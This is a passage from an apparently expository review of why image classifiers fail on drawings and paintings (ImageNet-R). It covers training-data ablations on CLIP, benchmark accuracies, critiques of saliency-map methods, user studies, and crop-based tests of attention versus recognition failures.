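*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that best isolates exposure to renditions. It used CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to captions from the web. In zero-shot classification, CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, without any training on that test's labels. CLIP's training data contained drawings as well as photographs, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the drawings and trained it again. This tested whether its high accuracy on drawings showed that it could generalise from photographs to unfamiliar styles, as some researchers had inferred.

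LAION-400M is a public collection of web pictures with captions. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million pictures, and one annotator sorted 19,000 of these by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. Pictures with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Ambiguous cases included tattoos with a lot of visible skin and sculptures with real objects around them. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

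The team then trained classifiers on the labels and applied them to the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on a validation set. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Most of the collection fell into neither set. The team also trained the same CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch on several sets of equal size.

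| Training set (57 million pictures) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets | Rendition test sets, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 40.78% |

Without renditions in training, average accuracy on seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, fell from 40.66% to 21.98%. On versions of the test sets with photographs and ambiguous pictures removed, it fell from 39.58% to 17.81%, a loss of more than half. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding photographs did not reduce it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plot ImageNet-R separately but do not give its accuracies as numbers. The plot shows that, at the same ImageNet accuracy, the CLIP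 models trained on photographs scored much closer to ImageNet-trained ResNets on ImageNet-R than the CLIP model trained on renditions did.

The results on the natural test sets lend particular support to the recognition view. These sets include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where backgrounds cause many errors, and the model trained without renditions did almost as well on them as the others. If removing renditions had damaged a general ability to pick objects out of their surroundings, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too. The model lacked something specific to renditions, most plausibly knowledge of what drawn and painted objects look like. However, picking an object out of a photograph is not the same as picking it out of a painting, and the team did not examine which regions the models used.

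Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects remained after the filtering, so some classes may have lost more training pictures than others. The steady accuracy on photographs makes this less of a concern for ImageNet classes. Because the labelling rule depends on texture, the experiment is probably better evidence about drawings and paintings than about plush toys and sculptures, which can have plenty of fine texture in a photograph.

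### Photographs inside ImageNet-R

Among 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures that Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled by hand, 22 were natural images, 859 were renditions and 119 were ambiguous. Their automatic classifiers labelled 9.75% of the full set of 30,000 as natural at the default thresholds and 3.56% at the strict ones. The hand count of 2.2%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, is probably the best estimate, because the classifiers are wrong fairly often at the default thresholds and leave 43.61% of ImageNet-R undecided at the strict ones.

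These photographs make ImageNet-R slightly easier than a set containing only renditions. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies them as accurately as other photographs of the same classes, at 92.1%. If they make up 2.2% of the set, its accuracy on the remaining pictures is about 34.8% instead of 36.1%. If they make up 9.75%, it is about 30%. The loss on true renditions would then be 57 to 62 points, so the photographs make the loss look smaller and do not cause it. They also matter for studies of individual errors, because an error on one of them provides no evidence about renditions.

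The reverse problem, renditions in ImageNet's training set, is minor. At the default thresholds, the classifiers marked 1.18% of the training pictures as renditions. Filtering out ImageNet's non-natural pictures before training ResNet-50s did not significantly change accuracy on any test set.

### Current accuracy

The best recent models make few errors on ImageNet-R. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of image models called PE and compared them with other leading models in zero-shot classification. The table includes CoCa, a 2022 Google model, and large and small versions of two 2025 models, PE and Google's SigLIP2.

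| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 86.3% | 96.5% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt (large) | 85.0% | 96.6% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| PE-core G (large) | 85.4% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 (small) | 78.2% | 91.7% | 55.0% | 73.6% |
| PE-core B (small) | 78.4% | 88.7% | 62.4% | 71.9% |

The top score on ImageNet-R has barely moved since CoCa. It is higher than the top score on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has fewer classes to choose from. SigLIP2-B/16, a small model, classifies 91.7% of ImageNet-R correctly but only 55.0% of ImageNet-A. This again suggests that recognising renditions and recognising difficult photographs are different abilities, although the larger models also use higher-resolution input, which may help more with the small objects in ImageNet-A.

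High scores show that the pictures contain enough information for a model to name the object, but not that a model can generalise from photographs to renditions, because these models almost certainly trained on renditions. PE was trained on 5.4 billion web pictures with text. Using strict thresholds, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 7.9% of the pictures in LAION were renditions. If PE's training set had at least that share, it included over 400 million renditions. The scores also do not explain why a network trained on photographs fails, since training on renditions could improve both which parts of a picture a model uses and how it interprets them.

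Zero-shot scores also depend on the text that represents each class. For ImageNet-R, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is an artistic rendering of" followed by the class name, but for ObjectNet it uses "This is a photo of a". The ImageNet-R text describes the style of the images, which gives the model an advantage that an ordinary ImageNet classifier does not have.

Researchers also compare models by freezing each network and training a linear classifier on top of it with ImageNet photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports such results for networks that learned from pictures without captions. DINOv3 reached 91.1% on ImageNet-R, its predecessor DINOv2 81.1%, and a similar network called Franca 67.6%. On ImageNet photographs, the three were within four points of each other. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on renditions, even when every classifier learns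 its labels from the same photographs. The networks differ in size and training data, so the cause of the gap is unclear from these results.

Further training on photographs can also make a model worse at recognising renditions. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered its ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.60% to 65.60%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs, fell even more, from 50.10% to 36.60%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model less robust in general, so the drop on ImageNet-R may not show that the model lost knowledge of renditions as it learned features specific to photographs, as the recognition view would predict.

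The best models now make few errors on renditions to study. A model with 96.5% accuracy misclassifies about 1,050 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 pictures, and some of those will have wrong or debatable labels. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of pictures that CLIP-ViT-L/14 misclassified at every zoom setting, and Taesiri and colleagues, who built it, estimate that 14.7% of its labels are wrong even after cleaning. ResNet-50 makes about 19,000 errors on ImageNet-R, but newer models classify most of those pictures correctly.

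## The view that explanation maps cannot tell the two apart

Accuracy alone cannot settle whether the attention view or the recognition view is right, so it matters whether a map, such as the "candle" map for the cartoon lighthouse, can show which kind of error a network made. Sceptics doubt that it can. Some methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned, and maps often fail to reveal faults that researchers planted. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence was, not what the network interpreted it as. These objections are independent and apply to different methods.

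### Maps that barely depend on the network

Because objects have edges, an algorithm that only marks sharp changes in brightness can produce what looks like a good explanation of a classifier without using the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of such an edge detector with explanation maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. They then devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

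The weight test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step until all the weights are random. The label test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set (each one reached over 95% accuracy on it), but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. In both tests, a map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the original network learned.

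Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes an input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, which gives a cleaner picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map to add fine detail. In the weight test, neither method's maps changed visibly on any network or dataset, however many layers the team randomised.

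A method with this defect would be especially misleading on renditions. In a line drawing of a lighthouse on a blank background, all the edges belong to the lighthouse, so the map would trace it no matter what the network had used. Nearly every error on such drawings would then look like a recognition failure. Adebayo and colleagues tested photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes, not renditions, but they found that the structure of the input showed through most clearly in sparse pictures, such as digits on an empty background.

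### Disputes about the randomisation tests

For some methods, the result depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues also tested gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients, which integrates gradients along a path from a baseline image. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both methods still showed the bird's outline after the team randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at heatmaps of absolute values would therefore see little difference between a trained network and a partly random one.

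Grad-CAM does not pass the weight test on every metric either. On SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look, its maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of Guided Backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the same kind of conflict, in which some metrics separated trained networks from random ones although the maps looked nearly the same. Researchers still use the weight test on newer networks, and the results still depend on the metric. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

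A map can also change for uninteresting reasons. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, and notes that this effect depends on how one draws the weights. A gradient map might therefore pass the randomization test partly because it became noisier. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that starts randomizing at the output layer.

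Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of pictures. Most ImageNet photographs contain one centred object, and a digit image contains nothing else. A random network may still respond to the only thing in the picture, so its map can resemble a trained network's map even when the method works properly. They argue that the test should average over different tasks $t$ that the picture $x$ could belong to:

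$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is far from zero, the method depends on the network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the natural task for each dataset.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map is known. In one, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the picture from a chosen group of five classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. Input gradients gave the same result. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona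 and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the original tests, but conclude that a carefully run test may be too easy to pass, since both methods passed it.

Their argument also points to a problem with renditions that arises even with good methods. If a sketch shows one object on white paper, we would expect the map for almost any network, even an untrained one, to highlight that object, so we learn very little from it about why the network made an error.

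### The constant-shift test

Randomisation changes the network and checks whether the map changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, did the reverse, making a change that leaves the network's behaviour exactly as it was and checking whether the map stays the same. They took a network that reads digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. Every pixel moves by a constant $m$, and a new bias in the first layer cancels the move:

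$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^\top (x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$$

Everything after the first layer's weighted sum is identical, so both networks have the same output and gradients for every image. A map that differs between them must depend on how the pixels are encoded.

Input gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which differed between the networks' inputs. If black is encoded as 0, this method assigns zero importance to the ink of a black line drawing, even if the network relied on it. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline but identical maps with a black one, because the black baseline shifts by the same amount as the input. When the shift was a chequered pattern, Integrated Gradients gave different maps with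 every baseline the team tried, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

| Method | Randomisation tests (Adebayo and colleagues) | Constant shift (Kindermans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Not tested |
| Gradient × input | Depends on the metric | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the metric | Depends on the baseline and the shift |

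Grad-CAM should pass the constant-shift test too, because it uses only the feature maps of a late layer and their gradients, which the shift does not affect. RISE would need care because it hides pixels by setting them to 0, which means white in the second encoding. Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data, which solves the problem for the uniform shift but not for every transformation.

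This objection is decisive against some methods but fairly weak against others. It is weak, for example, against Li and colleagues' count of maps that missed the object on ImageNet-A, because they used Grad-CAM, which passed the randomisation tests. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, which can be true even of an inaccurate map.

### Planted faults that maps miss

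A harder test is to build networks with known faults and see whether their maps look unusual. In Denain and Steinhardt (2022), *Auditing Visualizations*, the normal networks were 12 ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed used for training. Against these, the study set 24 ResNet-50s with seven types of anomaly. Some had learned from noisy, adversarially perturbed or artistically repainted pictures, which lowered the accuracy of most of them noticeably. Others had faults that ordinary accuracy mostly conceals:

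- Six networks had a backdoor, meaning that a small planted pattern in a picture made them misclassify it.
- Four networks trained on pictures of which some fraction, from 10% to 100%, had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner.
- One network trained on pictures with blurred faces.
- Three networks never saw a particular class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel).

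For a picture $x$, let $z$ be the suspect network's map and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the maps of the $n$ normal networks. The anomaly score divides the average distance from $z$ to the normal maps by the average distance among the normal maps themselves:

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to people. A method detects a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 pictures is higher than every normal network's average.

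| Anomaly | Networks | Detected by Grad-CAM | Detected by Integrated Gradients | Detected by Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, repainted or adversarial training pictures | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM detected only 4 of the 14 networks with subtle faults, while Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed the randomisation tests, detected 6. Denain and Steinhardt argue that their test is easy because real networks differ in much more than their random seed. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence about a method than passing it.

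The detection test is a less fair test of the maps when the fault shows only on certain pictures. Its 50 pictures came straight from ImageNet, with no backdoor pattern or printed number, so they could not trigger a fault that depended on such a cue. A follow-up test therefore compared 40 ordinary pictures with 40 that should trigger the fault. Its result is the probability that a random triggering picture gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance, and anything from 40% to 60% is indistinguishable from chance.

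All the map methods scored 94% or higher on backdoors. On pictures with a class number in the corner, however, Grad-CAM scored between 53% and 55% for all four networks. This counts against Grad-CAM, which supplies most of the attention view's map evidence, because its maps should reveal when a network uses evidence from outside the object, such as a number in the corner. Integrated Gradients scored 77% to 85% for three of the networks, but 42% for the one trained with a number on every picture.

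Leaving a class out of training comes close to creating a recognition failure on purpose. A network that never saw a backpack in training cannot label one correctly, however well it locates it in the image. Grad-CAM scored 59% on backpacks, 58% on academic gowns and 81% on Welsh springer spaniels. The backpack and gown results are near chance, as one would expect if both kinds of network used the same region of the image but only the normal networks could label it correctly.

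LPIPS may understate how useful the maps are, because it compares whole images without identifying objects. A faint spot in the corner might hardly affect the distance but be obvious to someone looking for it. However, people usually have to find a cue before they can look for it. Denain and Steinhardt cite later work by Adebayo and others, which found that explanations could not reveal spurious correlations that people did not already know about.

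### Maps and background sensitivity on RIVAL10

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared explanation maps with a direct measurement of how much networks depend on the background in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck, with a hand-drawn mask for each object. They froze a range of trained networks and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. All of them exceeded 90% accuracy, so they differed little in overall ability.

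The team then added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar{a}$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the RFS lies between −1 and 1. For example, a network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Higher values mean the network depends more on the object.

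The values differed widely between networks. ResNets with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, had much lower values than ordinary ResNets. So did networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels. Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the cells above half the maximum, and measured their overlap with the object masks. The average overlap was similar across the networks. Anyone who had only the maps would have concluded that these networks used the background about equally.

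The two measurements can disagree even if both are correct. Noise on the background can spoil the features a network computes for the object, which would lower its RFS even though its evidence still came from the object. A map from a coarse grid, cut off at half its maximum, also leaves out weaker contributions from the background. The result shows that average overlap with the object is a poor way to compare how much networks depend on backgrounds, but for these reasons it does not prove that Grad-CAM was wrong about any particular picture.

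Maps were more useful for finding individual cases. The team sorted the photographs by how much more of the map fell on the background than on the object, and found networks relying on water to classify ships and on twigs, branches and feeders to classify birds. Ships and birds had also shown low foreground sensitivity in the separate noise experiment. The maps therefore helped to explain differences between classes, although they did not reveal the differences between networks.

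### Where the evidence was and what it was

Suppose the "candle" map is accurate and falls entirely on the cartoon tower. The network may have confused the white column with wax or the lit lamp with a flame, or it may have responded to the flat, smooth colouring. The map would look much the same in each case. A map can give positive evidence that a network used the background, but it can identify a recognition failure only by elimination. If the network used the object and the answer was wrong, the network must have misrecognised the object. This inference is unreliable if the map is inaccurate or the label is wrong.

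Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps help people to understand a classifier well enough to predict it. Their 1,150 participants saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers on seven new ones, and did this three times. Some also saw explanation maps during the learning phase, but nobody saw maps during the test, where a map might have given away the answer. A control group got maps that did not come from the classifier and only marked eye-catching regions. After $K$ training pictures, the usefulness of a method is

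$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct guess after learning with maps})}{\Pr(\text{correct guess after learning without maps})}$$

A score above 1 therefore means that the maps helped. The overall score combines all three rounds.

The first of three tasks used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. The second used a classifier that distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which the team had chosen so that the outline alone would not identify the family. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused two ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox, and it had misclassified half of the pictures in the task.

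| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (not from the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hiding patches) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

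Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had seen its maps correctly guessed 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. This task involved an attention failure, and a map that highlights the snow reveals the classifier's rule. On the foxes, no method scored above 1, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The two kinds of fox look alike, and someone who knows that the classifier used the ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with which fox.

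Colin and colleagues considered other reasons for the failure on foxes. Neither the maps' faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, nor their visual complexity showed a pattern that could account for it. Usefulness did have a strong negative correlation with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This is suggestive at best, because there were only three tasks and the foxes differ from the other two in many ways.

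The leaf task shows that the distinction between where and what can be too strict. The useful evidence was inside the object, in details such as the leaf's veins and edge. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each helped significantly, while Grad-CAM's improvement was not significant. A map with fine enough detail can point to a part of the object, and people can sometimes work out what matters about it.

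The fox result may be too pessimistic for ImageNet-R. The dataset has no near-identical classes, so its errors are more often like confusing a lighthouse with a candle than confusing two kinds of fox. If a map highlighted the lit top of the tower, a viewer could at least come up with a possible explanation for the error, but the map would not confirm it.

### Spotting errors with maps or with examples

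If maps lack information about what the network recognised, people might judge its labels better with similar training pictures. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared the two. They showed 320 people a picture, the top label from a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw a map from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation (a method that searches for the few pixels that best preserve the class score), or from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were nearest to the test picture in the network's features.

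The table gives the results on ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The dog pictures come from 120 breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct ImageNet labels accepted | Wrong ImageNet labels rejected | Wrong dog labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.62% | 60.80% | 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 89.14% | 59.38% | 39.47% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 86.67% | 60.31% | 32.48% |
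| Prominent-object map | 83.77% | 60.42% | 46.18% |
| Three nearest training pictures | 89.28% | 63.33% | 33.01% |

Grad-CAM did not help people notice errors on ImageNet. It made them slightly more willing to accept a label, which was useful when the label was right. People did as well with a map that had no connection to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong. This is a serious problem for diagnosis by elimination, because a map that looks the same in both cases contains little information about why an answer is wrong.

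People shown the nearest training pictures did best on ImageNet errors, but they beat the Grad-CAM group by only 4 points. Each group judged a little over 300 such pictures, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The advantage over Grad-CAM was significant when the team included correct labels and adversarial images, with 76.1% of answers correct compared with 72.6%. The nearest pictures also did better in a study of 11 machine learning researchers. When the network is unsure and wrong, the nearest examples can make the mistake obvious, since they may share a colour pattern that the test picture lacks.

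On dogs, the examples made people worse at rejecting wrong labels than the confidence score alone did, and every group scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The nearest pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most people could not see the difference. Such examples therefore help only people who can tell the classes apart.

The team deliberately included many unusual cases, such as errors made with high confidence, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. When the team reweighted the results to match ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with heatmaps were about 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier with its best confidence threshold. People without heatmaps achieved about half of that gain. Maps can therefore help someone who checks mostly correct labels and still be of little use for diagnosing the wrong ones.

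### Maps combined with interventions

The sceptics have a strong case against relying on maps alone, especially maps that highlight the object. A map that highlights the background is somewhat better evidence, as the huskies and the RIVAL10 ships show. But Grad-CAM failed to reveal the printed numbers, so a map that doesn't highlight the background proves little. Maps can still be used to choose an experiment.

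If the "candle" map highlights the night sky, removing the sky should lower the "candle" score. If the score stays the same, the map was misleading. If the score falls and the network predicts "lighthouse", the natural diagnosis is an attention failure. If the score falls and the network predicts another wrong class, it probably could not recognise the tower either. A map that highlights the tower is much better evidence of a recognition failure if the network still makes the error after everything but the tower is removed.

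Cropping was a check of this kind for ImageNet-A, and it corrected far fewer errors than the Grad-CAM maps alone would have suggested.

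## How many errors disappear when the model's focus is corrected

If many errors on renditions are attention failures, better crops and further training to ignore backgrounds should both correct them. On ImageNet-R, the best possible crop corrected 40% of ResNet-50's errors, while the extra training corrected about 4% of errors in a group of vision transformers. Much of that difference comes from how the crop experiment counted successes.

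### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues reframed each picture in 324 ways. They resized it to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They divided each resized version into a 3-by-3 grid and cut out a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling any space beyond the picture's edge with black. A square shows only a small part of the picture when the shorter side is 1,024 pixels, but usually shows the whole picture, small and surrounded by black, when it is 64.

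A picture counted as correct if the network named it correctly in at least one crop. The share of such pictures is the upper-bound accuracy, the score the network would get if someone always chose the best crop for it. The team also reported this figure for the 36 most useful crops. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the share of one-crop errors that 36 crops rescued:

$$\text{share rescued} = \frac{a_{36} - a_1}{100 - a_1}$$

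Here $a_1$ is the accuracy with one standard crop and $a_{36}$ the accuracy with the best of 36, both in per cent.

| Test set | One crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 | Errors rescued by 36 crops | 36 random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% | 77% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.91% | 41.71% | 47.64% | 24% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% | 56% | 18% |
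| ImageNet-R | 35.39% | 61.42% | 68.84% | 40% | 18% |
| ObjectNet | 36.18% | 69.60% | 76.83% | 52% | 31.85% |

Correcting the model's focus fixed a smaller share of errors on renditions than on photographs. The fairest comparisons are between test sets with the same number of classes. The share was 24% on ImageNet-Sketch against 77% on ImageNet, and 40% on ImageNet-R against 56% on ImageNet-A. The second pair may understate the difference, because ImageNet-A excludes every photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly in any of ten crops.

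CLIP-ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 87.74% with one crop to 98.60% with the best of 36 crops and 99.20% with the best of 324. Using the best of 36 crops corrected about 89% of its errors. CLIP's training images included many renditions, and it could name almost every object in ImageNet-R in at least one crop.

### Why the rescued shares are too high

Cropping can correct 40% of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-R and 89% of CLIP's, but these errors are not necessarily all attention failures. The true label decides which crop counts, and a network in ordinary use doesn't have that label. The choice of the 36 crops also favours high figures, because the team chose them separately for each network and test set, repeatedly adding whichever crop gave the correct answer for the most pictures not yet covered.

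A control on ordinary ImageNet photographs shows how lenient this scoring is. Taesiri and colleagues covered the main objects, leaving only the background. ResNet-50 classified 6.18% of these pictures correctly with one crop and 30.30% with the best of roughly 230. The extra 24 points could not have come from focusing on the object, because it was hidden. Random guessing with that many attempts could reach about 23%.

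With 36 guesses, the chance of hitting the right class by luck is 18% on ImageNet-R and 3.6% on ImageNet. If luck corrects 18% of the errors that better framing cannot fix, the share that framing fixes would be about 27% on ImageNet-R and 46% on ImageNet-A, while the figures for ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch would hardly change. This adjustment is rough because a network often repeats the same wrong answer from crop to crop, which makes lucky corrections less likely, but when its answer changes it tends to pick a plausible class, which makes them more likely.

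Reframing also changes more than the network's focus. Zooming in enlarges the object, while zooming out shrinks it and blurs fine texture but usually keeps the background. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming out matters most for abstract pictures, and suggest it makes the overall shape easier to recognise. In one sketch, the standard crop had cut off most of the animal. So an error that disappears when the picture shrinks may well have been a recognition failure.

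The photographs in ImageNet-A and the renditions in ImageNet-R differ more when the results are broken down by type of zoom than they do in the totals. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 could classify 48.72% of the pictures only by zooming in, and zoomed-out crops worked for 12.95%. On ImageNet-R, 12.05% of the pictures required zooming in and another 3.13% required zooming out, while zoomed-out crops worked for 52.36%. (The appendix table with these figures labels the two test sets the other way round, which contradicts the paper's other tables.) At most 19% of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-R therefore needed a closer view, compared with about half on ImageNet-A.

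### Choosing crops without the true label

Taesiri and colleagues also tested rules that do not use the true label. One takes the class with the highest confidence in any crop, and another averages the confidences over all crops. They applied both to zoomed-in crops and compared the results with the older ten-crop method, which uses the four corners and centre of a picture and their mirror images.

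| Network and rule | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one crop | 0.21% | 35.39% |
| ResNet-50, zoomed-in crops, highest confidence | 16.11% | 33.58% |
| ResNet-50, zoomed-in crops, average | 6.23% | 32.73% |
| ResNet-50, ten crops, highest confidence | 2.43% | 38.23% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14, one crop | 71.28% | 87.74% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14, zoomed-in crops, highest confidence | 76.57% | 84.12% |
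| CLIP-ViT-L/14, zoomed-in crops, average | 68.16% | 83.54% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14, ten crops, highest confidence | 78.25% | 90.01% |

Zooming in raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 16 points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by about two. The ten-crop method did best on ImageNet-R, where it removed 4% of ResNet-50's errors and 19% of CLIP's, far below the 40% and 89% that could be removed using the true label. The lower figures probably understate the number of attention failures, because a network can be most confident about the wrong crop. But they suggest that zooming in on one part of a rendition rarely helps ResNet-50.

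The team had more success with MEMO, a method that adjusts a network separately for each test picture. MEMO makes 16 altered copies of the picture, changes the network's weights so that the average prediction across the copies becomes more confident, and then classifies the original. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.17% to 40.81%. With AugMix distortions, it rose to 41.28%. Since crops did no better than distortions, the gain is little evidence that correcting the model's focus helped.

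A detector can choose crops more sensibly than a fixed grid. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, used one that draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without knowing the possible classes. It gives each box $k$ a score $w_k$ for how object-like the contents are. The classifier then labels the contents of each box with confidence $p_k$, and the method keeps the box

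$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \, w_k\, p_k$$

The score $w_k$ penalizes boxes that show only a fragment of an object, which a classifier may label with high confidence. Janouskova and colleagues report that these crops improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet without further training. Accuracy improved for both SigLIP2, one of the leading models on ImageNet-R, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network. The crops lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, because the background there often helps. To recover this loss, the team used the answer for the whole picture whenever its weighted confidence was at least as high as the crop's.

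The detector experiment is better evidence for the attention view than the upper-bound accuracies are, because the detector chooses the crop without using the true label. The result also suggests that the fixed grid failed on ImageNet-R partly because its squares cut through objects. However, a detector's crop enlarges the object as well as removing the background. Li and colleagues separated those two effects on ImageNet-A, but the detector experiment did not separate them on renditions.

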